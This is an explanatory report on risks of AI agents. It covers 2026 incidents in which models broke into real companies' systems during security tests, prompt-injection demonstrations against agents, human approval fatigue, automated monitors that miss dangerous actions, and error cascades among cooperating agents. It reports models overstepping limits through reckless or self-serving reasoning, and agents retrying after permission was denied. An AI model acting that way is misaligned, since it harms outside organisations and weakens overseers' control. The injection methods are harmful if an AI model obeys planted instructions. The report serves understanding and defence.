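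In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models believed they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that judgement and admitted that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. It now identifies two kinds of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic found no sign that any model had a goal beyond its task, worked with other agents or tried to hide its actions.

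Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. But the September experiments weaken one reassuring finding in the July report, that the newest of the three models had stopped by itself when it recognised a real company. When Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of cases. The model may have stopped by luck the first time, and the same could be true of Gemini.

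In a simulated version of the exercise, the later models Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action roughly 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. One of Anthropic's new monitoring systems, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. Other safeguards would have caught it, including the filters on a released product. All these results come from Anthropic, which built the models. It has signed an agreement giving METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

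### Following injected instructions

The Hacker News describes two demonstrations of prompt injection against agents built on OpenClaw, a platform for personal AI agents. The security company Imperva hid instructions in shared contacts and location pins, and the agent carried them out without the user seeing them. Varonis, another security company, gave a test agent a mailbox of invented business data. The agent sent mock access keys and a fake customer list to an outside address in response to a single ordinary-looking email.

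OpenClaw's developers have fixed the flaw that Imperva found. No patch can fix the weakness that the Varonis test exposed, because the agent's job is to read emails and act on them. The remedy is to limit what the agent can do without approval. Longer runs increase the risk because each web page or message the agent reads gives someone another chance to plant an instruction.

These tests prove that the attack works but don't measure how often criminals succeed with it. Real cases may also be hard to recognise, because a victim who never sees the planted text may conclude that the agent made a mistake. Al Hasan and Biswas's collection would not reveal many attacks either, since they set out to study harm during ordinary use.

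### What incident counts can show

The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database had listed 30 incidents by October 2026, while Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed 547 from 13 sets of bug reports. The counts differ largely because the two projects looked in different places and counted different things, and neither is an estimate of how many incidents have happened.

Many incidents never become public. Two of the organisations whose systems Claude entered had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic first searched 141,006 test runs but missed the fourth incident because it overlooked a set of transcripts. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases that were similarly severe. OpenAI was still reviewing its agents' logs in September 2026, so its count of incidents could rise. Most firms that use agents have no reason to publish such a search, and Al Hasan and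 Biswas warn that public bug reports probably underrepresent problems that companies resolve internally.

Disclosure can also come late. Google confirmed the break-ins on 18 September, about four months after they happened, following a report in The Wall Street Journal. Irregular told Sabin that it had notified the AI companies in late July, so Google is known to have stayed silent for a little under two months, although the headline of TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) says it kept the incidents quiet for months.

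Other counts are too high. The AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, lists what appears to be the same event at Meta twice. One entry, *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026), classifies it as harm to property. According to the other, *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026), no damage occurred. AI generated the summaries in both entries. Anyone adding up the monitor's entries would count the event twice and could not tell whether it had caused harm.

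The number of incidents depends on what counts as one. Anthropic counts seven runs as four incidents because four of the runs attacked the same company. Irregular argues that every disclosure after 30 July concerns the same underlying issue, which it traces to a single test scenario, and that these are "not materially separate incidents". Irregular's approach is reasonable for counting causes, but it doesn't show how many victims there were. Its claim of a single scenario is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the first three incidents came from a different scenario. Anthropic's four incidents do not include a case that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and that the model then took unauthorised actions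 online.

A failure rate should be calculated only from runs in which the failure could have happened. Anthropic's July figures show six harmful runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Dividing all seven harmful runs by the 481 million transcripts in the later search gives about one in 69 million, but most of those transcripts had nothing to do with hacking exercises. Irregular puts the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. None of these figures applies to an office worker's agent, which has ordinary safeguards and hasn't been told to break into anything.

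Reports of failures in everyday use usually don't show how many tasks agents attempted. Al Hasan and Biswas found that bug fixing and system setup accounted for more than 65 percent of reported failures, and they describe severe failure as rising with an agent's freedom to change things. That may well be true, but they acknowledge that their data can't give a failure rate for any task. Bug fixing may account for many of the reports because it is what people use coding agents for most. Trends over time have the same weakness. The number of risk labels in their collection rose from 47 in June 2025 to 100 in July, which could reflect worse behaviour, more users or a greater willingness to complain.

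## When should a person approve an agent's action, and how well does approval work?

Approval lets a person stop a harmful action, such as the Replit agent's deletion of Jason Lemkin's database, before it takes effect. It fails mainly when people tire and approve by habit, when they do not understand an action well enough to judge it, or when they approve actions that each look harmless but together do harm.

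### Approval by habit

The most detailed usage data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which until August 2026 asked users by default to approve its commands and file changes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's own model to classify millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned off all approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (stretches of work between the agent's starting and stopping), compared with 5 percent for users with about 10 sessions.

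Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. Experienced users do interrupt the agent more often, which supports this conclusion, but they may also do so because they set harder tasks. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than trust.

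Later data also suggest that people approve prompts out of habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of permission prompts but rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent showed them. The high approval rate alone is weak evidence of habit, because most commands are safe. To find out whether people notice the dangerous ones, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

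The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and a bad command could not damage their own work. They might be more careful when their own work is at risk. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have been the people who clicked through prompts fastest from the start. Anthropic published the result to support a product that replaces these prompts.

People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), an experiment in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to decide on every action approved these seven 40 percent of the time. About a third let the agent buy a $25 airport lounge pass, and about a third let it permanently delete an old timesheet. Some of these approvals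 were probably genuine choices, since 88 percent approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Excluding that call, the approval rate was 32 percent.

One possible reason for the difference is that unwanted requests were common in Yan's study and rare in Anthropic's. They are also rare in most real work, so Anthropic's lower detection rate may be more realistic.

### Actions that reviewers cannot judge

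*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Uninformative prompts also give users little reason to read later ones.

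Technical expertise may not help people notice attacks on an agent. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 participants realistic tasks with agents they had secretly compromised. In one scenario, a hidden note in a résumé could bias a hiring agent's recommendation. Only 8.6 percent of participants noticed an attack, and technical experts sometimes did worse than others because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its content. The most effective warnings interrupted people's work and were easy to check.

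A reviewer can also understand an action perfectly and still miss the harm, because the evidence lies in earlier steps. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give this example:

1. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor summary totals only.
2. A supplier's note contains a prompt injection, which leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv.
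3. The agent asks for approval to send report.csv to the auditor.

The user has approved the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. Only someone who connects the file to the earlier copying will see that sending it breaks the user's instruction.

Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 approval decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions. With an ordinary prompt, the volunteers approved 55 percent of these requests. They approved 43 percent when the prompt gave the exact details of the action, and 33 percent when it also included the user's original instruction and a full log. Adding a short statement of the combined consequence lowered the rate to 24 percent, although that last drop could be due to chance.

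The prompts that stated an action's consequences worked better but took longer to read, and the median decision time rose from 16 seconds to 33. Reviewers also became slightly more likely to reject legitimate requests. Stating the consequences did not help when the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps.

### When is it worth asking?

A simple rule compares the loss that a prompt is likely to prevent with the cost of asking. Let p be the chance that the action is wrong, L the loss if it goes ahead, d the chance that the reviewer notices, and c the cost of asking, which is mostly the person's time. Without a prompt, the expected loss is p × L. With a prompt, a wrong action goes ahead only if the reviewer misses it, so the expected cost is p × (1 − d) × L + c. Asking is therefore worthwhile when:

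**p × d × L > c**

In the table below, d comes from Anthropic's testers, and c is the 16 seconds an ordinary prompt took in Hossain and colleagues' study, valued at £30 an hour. The error rate and the losses (L) are invented. L is £3 for the file edit because someone can restore the old version in a few minutes, and £200 for the payment because nobody can get the money back.

| Action | p | d | L | Loss prevented (p × d × L) | Cost of asking (c) | Ask? |
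|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File edit that can be undone | 1% | 17% | £3 | £0.005 | £0.14 | No |
| Payment that cannot be undone | 1% | 17% | £200 | £0.34 | £0.14 | Yes |
| The same payment after 50 prompts | 1% | 5% | £200 | £0.10 | £0.14 | No |

Asking about the file edit would save only £0.03 even if the reviewer caught every error, so it would not be worthwhile. Asking about the payment is worthwhile if d is above about 7 percent.

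The payment in the last row is still risky despite the "no". Its expected loss is £2, and asking a tired reviewer would prevent only £0.10 of that. The principal should find a fresh reviewer, improve the approval prompt or limit what the agent can spend. For a £20,000 payment, even the tired reviewer is worth asking, because asking prevents an average loss of £10. But 95 percent of wrong payments would still go through.

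The rule also leaves out how one prompt affects the next. Suppose the agent asks for approval of 50 file edits before the £200 payment. Those prompts cost about £7 in reviewer time and prevent at most about £0.25 of loss. If they also reduce d from 17 to 5 percent, the payment prompt is worth £0.24 less.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this effect with 125 actions by coding agents. The simulated reviewer was perfect at first but became less reliable after a set number of requests. When that number was 25, sending every action to the reviewer let 57 percent of the dangerous ones through, while sending only the riskiest 64 percent of actions let 42 percent of them through. An attacker could also exploit the simulated reviewer's fatigue. When a guard referred most routine actions to the reviewer, a malicious request sent after 50 routine ones succeeded 40 percent of the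 time. Turan assumed that reviewers tire, so the simulation cannot show how fast real people do.

An organisation can estimate d for its own reviewers by planting known errors in an agent's work and counting how many the reviewers catch. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest treating missed errors as a sign that a reviewer needs a break, a different task or more training. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the results.

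### Relying less on approval

An agent with no access to a bank account cannot make a wrong payment, even if a tired reviewer approves one. But it is hard to predict what access a task will need. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) compared two AI models that choose permissions for each task. One model removed at least one necessary permission in 21 percent of tasks. The other did so in 11 percent but left more unnecessary risk.

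Users often make permissions too broad. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written standing rules that allow certain commands without a prompt, and many of these rules would allow almost any command. Advance rules help only if people are willing to refuse actions with them. Yan asked some participants to choose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money and deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67 percent of the excessive actions they were asked about. Overall, this group blocked fewer excessive actions than the group that decided on every action separately.

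Making actions reversible lowers L. Backups and version control, which keeps earlier copies of files, let people undo edits, and an agent can save an email as a draft instead of sending it. Of nearly a million tool calls in Anthropic's February study, only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. An agent that asked for approval only on those would ask about once every 125 actions. The share may be higher outside software, which accounted for nearly half the calls. The estimate also relies on Anthropic's model, which judged each call without seeing the whole run.

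A spending limit also lowers L. If the agent can spend no more than £50, asking a fresh reviewer for approval prevents at most about £0.09 of expected loss at the error rate in the table, which is less than the cost of asking. The limit should apply to the whole run, because otherwise the agent could make ten £50 payments.

An agent can also ask for approval less often if the user checks its work at the end of each stage. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, developed a method for deciding where to put these checkpoints. It weighs the time a check takes against the time the user would otherwise expect to spend finding the first error and having the agent redo everything after it. In a test with 48 people, 81 percent preferred checkpoints to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.5 percent less time with checkpoints. But the method minimises time and assumes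 that every error can be fixed, so an irreversible payment needs its own approval wherever the checkpoints fall. Claude Code users reject a large share of plans, which is a hopeful sign that people review a whole stage more carefully than single commands.

Developers can also train agents to stop and ask. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This works only if the agent recognises that it is unsure. During the 2026 cybersecurity tests, Claude Opus 4.7 usually stated that it had permission to attack a real company, so it saw no need to ask. Even when a user denies permission, the agent may keep trying. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a denial.

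Anthropic now relies mainly on an automated check. On 14 August 2026 it began making "auto mode", in which a second model reviews risky actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans. Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands from the tester study. Willison, a software developer and blogger, agrees that this is better than constant prompts but notes that the other 11 percent would still have run.

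The check did worse on harder tests. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites outside testing in which it missed as many as 81 percent. Anthropic still advises that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

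### Full autonomy or approval of every step?

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints. They compare the benefits and risks of agents at five levels of autonomy and conclude that risks to safety, privacy and security grow as people give up control. Some benefits also grow, but the researchers find no clear benefit that requires full autonomy. They also cite a 1980 false alarm in which computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and people discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems.

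Supporters of full autonomy argue that it could compensate for human error and help researchers understand human intelligence. Some also expect artificial general intelligence to be fully autonomous and to help solve problems such as climate change. Mitchell and her co-authors reply that people should keep some control over even such a system.

Their definition of full autonomy is hard to apply because ordinary coding agents already write and run new code, usually within limits that someone else has set. Full autonomy therefore depends on whether an agent can get past those limits. The argument supports limits that an agent cannot remove, but it does not imply that a person must approve every step.

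Requiring a person to approve every step would remove much of the benefit of using an agent. One participant in Zhou and colleagues' research said that if every step needed checking, "I'd rather do it myself". Anthropic opposes rules that require such approval, arguing that they would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Such rules could also give false assurance, because people who see a complete record of approvals may assume that someone considered each action, even if the reviewer approved them without thinking.

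In their 2026 paper, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi add that relying on agents can erode the skills people need to supervise them. They draw on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when it fails. They argue that people's adaptation to search engines doesn't show that they will adapt to agents, because a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts.

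Anthropic wants rules to focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. That can work for a coding task that lasts an hour, but nobody can interrupt a payment that takes a second. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) describes a similar problem with a proposal to let agents handle software failures first and call a person only when they are stuck. By then, the agent's attempts to fix the failure may have made it worse, and the person must work out what the agent did as well as what originally went wrong. The ability to intervene is therefore not enough for irreversible actions. The system has to stop and ask a person before it takes them, and that person should not already be worn out by routine prompts.

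## How do errors and bad instructions spread among agents that work together?

Suppose three agents order supplies for a company. A research agent reads a forum post by someone who has heard that the maker of the company's printer toner may stop selling it in March. The agent writes in its summary that the maker will stop selling the toner in March. A planner receives the summary but not the post, and writes an instruction to buy a two-year supply now. A purchasing agent receives an order for 400 cartridges and pays for them, although the rumour was false.

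Each handoff removed a reason for doubt. The research agent dropped the words "has heard" and "may". The planner could not see that the claim came from an anonymous post, so it treated the claim as a research finding. The purchasing agent received only an order based on the claim, and nothing in the order suggested that there was a fact to check. If the company's records now give the end of sales as the reason for the purchase, the research agent may later find them and count them as a second source. This is a cascading failure, in which a fault in one agent causes further faults in others.

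Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, ran a simulated sales workflow 150 times with ten recent AI models. In one run, a meeting transcript recorded that a finance manager was personally inclined to support an 18 percent discount, which the pricing committee had not approved. A later summary left out that limitation, the customer database listed the request as reviewed, and the email to the customer presented the discount as approved.

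The errors built up in the same order across the runs. Of 146 first summaries, 137 misstated how firm the information was, but only three misstated whether anyone had made a decision. The customer database came next, and 43 of its 150 entries got the decision wrong. In 38 of the 150 runs, the final email to the customer was wrong about whether the discount had been approved or submitted for approval. Handoffs also give agents a chance to catch mistakes, and later steps stopped 60 of 96 errors before they reached the customer.

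Information can also be lost gradually. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each of 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-3.5 then rewrote each article repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or with humor. After every rewrite, a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 answered the questions and GPT-4 marked the answers. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 percent to under 60 percent by the eighth rewrite. If the loss was steady, each rewrite lowered the share by about 6 percent of its previous value, which a reader of any single version could easily miss.

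GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and asking for a humorous rewrite makes distortion more likely. A wrong answer may also mean that a fact was lost rather than replaced with a false one. The experiment is stronger evidence that losses accumulate when nobody goes back to the original than it is of how fast they accumulate in current systems.

### What goes wrong in failed runs

Many studies of these failures use the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues introduced in 2025. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups and covers 1,642 records of runs from seven frameworks (software packages for building multi-agent systems). *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) and *LumiMAS* (2025) describe what the groups contain. The last column applies the groups to the toner order.

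| Group | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System design issues | Agents depart from their task or role, or have no rule for when to stop | The research agent's role requires a source for every claim, and it leaves the source out |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Agents restart a conversation, drift off the task, withhold information or ignore one another's input | The planner does not ask where the claim came from |
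| Task verification | Agents check intermediate or final results badly or not at all | No agent looks at the maker's website before paying |

Here, "inter-agent misalignment" means a breakdown in coordination, not the pursuit of aims that developers do not want. The groups also overlap, since a single bad purchase can involve all three.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues' conclusion that "improvements in the base model capabilities will be insufficient" to deal with every failure mode. The argument is that capable agents can still fail if the system gives them the wrong information or makes no one responsible for checking. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes such a case, in which a chain of agents produced a confident probability because later agents never checked whether earlier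 ones had found any real evidence.

MAST fits some systems better than others. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the runs used to build MAST came from agents that shared a coordinator and a workspace. Some of MAST's failure modes, such as losing the conversation history, do not arise in the same way when each agent keeps its own records. Agents that act for different principals, whose interests may conflict, can also fail in ways that MAST does not include. For example, they may never discover that one of them has an ability the others need.

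A team can break a rule even when no agent makes a mistake that another could catch. In another of Ma and colleagues' simulations, several service agents could each compensate the same customer. Together they exceeded the organisation's overall limit in 47 of 60 runs, although each could stay within its own limit, so checking the agents one at a time would have missed the problem.

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied agents that discuss a question over several rounds. They ran 7,300 tasks in areas such as medicine, finance and coding, and analysed 3,211 multi-round discussions that ended in a wrong answer. Agents failed to correct an error in 95 percent of these discussions and reached agreement in a faulty way in 83 percent. The 95 percent figure is not surprising, since almost any discussion that ends in a wrong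 answer has failed to correct an error.

Reasoning errors were equally common, at 35 percent, in the failed discussions and in a comparison set of 500 successful ones, and 91 percent of the successful discussions contained at least one error of some kind. But agents agreed too early in 71 percent of the failures and only 20 percent of the successes, and they held on to a wrong framing of the question in 60 percent of the failures and 8 percent of the successes. The successful groups were therefore much better at recovering from their mistakes.

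The agents in this study ran on freely downloadable models, some of them small, and mostly exchanged arguments. Pitre and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to agents that write software, use many tools or work through shared files. AI models labeled the failures, though their labels agreed fairly well with human labels. Premature agreement often came before other errors, but the data do not show that it caused them.

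### When more agents help and when they hurt

The failures above do not show whether a single agent would have done better. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on six kinds of task. Every system had the same tools and the same total allowance of text for reasoning. The study tested 260 combinations of task, model and arrangement of agents, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The table shows each team's success rate relative to a single agent's.

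| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line work | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Across all tasks and arrangements, the average effect of using a team was close to zero. Financial analysis suits a team because one agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. In Minecraft, though, every action depends on the one before. A single agent crafted a wall by looking up the recipe and moving the stone into place. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. Their messages to each other took up text that a single agent could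 have used for the task.

Adding agents also tended to hurt performance when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time, though office work was a partial exception. Of Kim and colleagues' results, this threshold held up best when they tested them in different ways. But it comes from models that were current in 2025, and the software and command-line results rest on only 20 tasks per combination.

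The study's most dramatic numbers are for how much each arrangement amplifies errors. Its "trace-level" measure uses the text of each run to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. The last column below instead compares each arrangement's failure rate with a single agent's, calculated from the overall success rates.

| Arrangement | How the agents work | Success rate | Trace-level amplification | Failures relative to a single agent |
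|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Alone | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | Separately; a program joins their results without comparing them | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | As peers who debate | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | Under a coordinator, with some messages between peers | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |
| Centralised | Under a coordinator that checks their results | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |

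Kim and colleagues estimate that failed tasks increased by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3, so the factor of 17.2 doesn't mean that independent agents produce 17 times as many wrong answers. The trace-level measure did not predict performance by itself once they accounted for other features of coordination. The independent teams also had an unusually weak design, because their results were never put to a vote or compared in any other way.

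The ranking is still useful. A coordinator that compares results can stop an error before it enters the final answer. Centralised teams also left out necessary context less often than single agents did. Letting agents message each other as well as the coordinator made the system harder to run. These hybrid teams had a coordination failure rate of 12.4 percent, compared with 1.8 percent for centralised teams.

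Most later comparisons also favour single agents when both use equal computing resources. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) found that single agents did as well as teams or better on questions that require several linked facts, when both were given the same amount of reasoning text. They argue on theoretical grounds that a message between agents cannot contain more information about the problem than its sender had, and usually contains less, so a single agent that uses everything it has read has an advantage. Real models sometimes lose track of long material, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive in those cases.

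In *At Equal Inference Cost* (2026), a team of agents only matched a single agent, even when the team had two to three times the computing power. *PACE* (2026), which pools results from many studies, reports that teams beat a single agent's first attempt in 37 percent of 358 comparisons. When the single agent could make several attempts, teams won only 24 percent of 360 comparisons. One study supplied half of the 358 comparisons, so the percentages depend heavily on that study's choice of tasks.

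Two papers report exceptions. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), debate and a related method beat repeated answers from one model by 1.3 and 2.7 percentage points at roughly equal cost. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) reports much larger gains on hard tasks where every result can be scored and the best one kept. Ten teams of ten agents beat 100 separate agents on 10 of 12 tasks. On a task that involved writing a computer-checkable proof, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best separate agent scored 19.0.

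One team of 100 agents did worse than ten teams of ten on all four tasks where the study compared them. On two of those tasks, it also did worse than the best of 100 agents working alone. This may be because a wrong idea in a team of ten can mislead at most nine other agents, while the other nine teams continue without it.

### Why redundancy disappoints

One way to reduce errors is to ask several agents the same question and take the majority answer. If three agents are each wrong 10 percent of the time and their errors are independent, exactly two will be wrong 2.7 percent of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9), and all three will be wrong 0.1 percent of the time. The majority will then be wrong only 2.8 percent of the time.

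Now suppose all three agents are wrong together in 5 percent of cases, perhaps because they share a model or have read the same false web page. If each agent's overall error rate is still 10 percent, each errs independently in about 5.3 percent of the remaining cases. The majority is then wrong about 5.8 percent of the time, roughly twice as often as when all their errors were independent.

| Number of voters | Wrong majority with independent errors | Wrong majority with 5% shared errors |
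|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |

Adding more voters cannot bring the second figure below 5 percent, because voting cannot correct an error that every voter makes. This is called correlated failure, and it can happen even if the agents exchange no messages. Hammond and colleagues warn that it could affect agents belonging to unconnected people, since a few models may come to power most agents.

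Sales claims for voting often depend on agents making their errors independently. Patel and colleagues, who work for the AI company Lyzr, calculate that five agents with 5 percent error rates would reach a wrong majority only 0.11 percent of the time. They justify assuming independence by giving each agent a different random starting point. If all five agents were wrong together in even 1 percent of cases, the majority would be wrong at least nine times as often.

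Language models' errors are far from independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, so the vote discarded many correct answers. Weak models in the group cannot fully explain the vote's low accuracy, because 15 independent voters who were each right only 75 percent of the time would reach a correct majority about 98 percent of the time.

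Using models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. In one set of tests, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies have disclosed no direct link between them.

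Confidence also doesn't show which shared answers are wrong. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude models sometimes chose the same wrong option with high confidence, though the sample had only 46 questions and some may have been faulty. All these figures come from test questions with a few fixed answers, where two models can also agree by chance, so they don't show how often agents would independently choose the same harmful action.

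### Conformity among agents

Agents that begin with different answers may lose that independence once they talk. In the agent discussions that Pitre and colleagues studied, consensus problems became more common in the second round, when agents first saw one another's answers. Groups ended with the right answer more than 90 percent of the time when their initial majority was right, but about a third of the time when it was wrong. Agents in a correct minority changed the group's answer in 5.8 percent of all discussions and failed to change it in 13.5 percent.

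Giving agents access to evidence helped more than adding agents. On two sets of questions that required several facts, letting agents look things up cut the failure rate from 75 to 36 percent. Increasing the team from three agents to seven had no significant effect, because the larger teams made fewer reasoning errors but suppressed correct minorities more often. Groups also did better on medical questions, where their discussions relied more on evidence and they corrected about 60 percent of wrong initial majorities.

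*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) argues that better models can make conformity worse, because they write more persuasive justifications for whatever answer comes first. It reports that large models reached almost total agreement and corrected very few errors, while small models stayed more independent. This is a position paper, and capable models may also agree because they are right. But when agents have only copied one another, people may mistake their agreement for confirmation.

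The status of whoever makes a false claim can also affect whether an agent accepts it. Ma and colleagues asked a reviewing agent to find the cause of a technical incident that a simulated coworker had wrongly blamed on an outside vendor. The agent blamed the vendor in 1.7 percent of runs when the claim came from an intern, and in 20 percent when it came from a vice-president with power over the agent. Agents that received the claim from the vice-president also opened fewer of the records that could have revealed the real cause.

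A smaller follow-up varied the colleague's title and power separately. Power raised the error rate by 25 percentage points and title did not raise it, but with 48 runs the effect of power could be due to chance. If the effect is real, agents may be especially slow to question a coordinator, which decides what work they receive. Agents can also adopt goals from their peers, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

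### When does a false claim keep spreading?

A simple rule from the study of epidemics gives the point at which a problem grows. Suppose each affected agent contacts k others, and each of those accepts the false claim with probability q. On average, one affected agent then creates k × q new ones. The problem grows when:

**k × q > 1**

If an affected agent has ten contacts, and each has a 15 percent chance of accepting the error or instruction, it affects an average of 1.5 others in the next round. At that rate, an average of about 7.6 agents are newly affected in the fifth round and 58 in the tenth. If a check lowers the chance of acceptance to 5 percent, each affected agent affects an average of 0.5 others, and the spread reaches an average of two agents in total, including the first. Limiting each agent to six contacts would also stop the growth, since each would then affect an average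 of 0.9 others (6 × 0.15).

These are averages, so even at 1.5, a claim that starts with one agent dies out by chance about 37 percent of the time. The rule also assumes that each contact is with an agent that has not yet encountered the claim. This becomes less true as the claim reaches more of the network, so growth slows.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, add the possibility that agents keep repeating a claim until they correct or forget it. In their model, β is the chance that an exposure leads an agent to adopt the claim, and δ is the chance that an affected agent drops it in a given round. A third quantity, ρ, describes how strongly the network's connections let a claim multiply. If every agent receives messages from k others, ρ is simply k. A claim grows at first when:

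**β × ρ > δ**

In experiments with teams of peers, the rate at which an agent adopted a claim from another agent (β) was 0.37, and the rate at which agents dropped it (δ) was 0.025. If each agent hears from three others (ρ = 3), β × ρ is 1.11, about 44 times δ. The claim spreads easily because agents almost never drop it.

Xie and colleagues obtained these values by placing a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in one agent's instructions and recording which agents went on to rely on it. In five of the six frameworks they tested, every agent eventually adopted the notice, even in some teams that included a reviewer. Because the notice was part of the first agent's standing instructions, that agent had more reason to accept it than a claim from a web page. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what happens after an error enters the system than of how easily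 one enters.

In a team with a coordinator, an error spreads much further if it starts with the coordinator than if it starts with a worker. When Xie and colleagues planted the notice with the coordinator, it reached the whole team in both frameworks they tested, but when they planted it with a worker, the infection rate was 9.7 percent in one framework and 15.9 percent in the other. A coordinator can therefore filter out a worker's mistake.

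The growth conditions are a poor guide to harm in a simple chain like the one that bought the toner. Each agent passes its work to only one other, so k × q cannot exceed 1 and an error never multiplies. But the error can still reach the last agent, which may be the only one that can spend money. If each agent accepts the error with probability 0.92, the value Xie and colleagues found for layered teams, it survives four handoffs about 72 percent of the time.

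### Prompt injection from agent to agent

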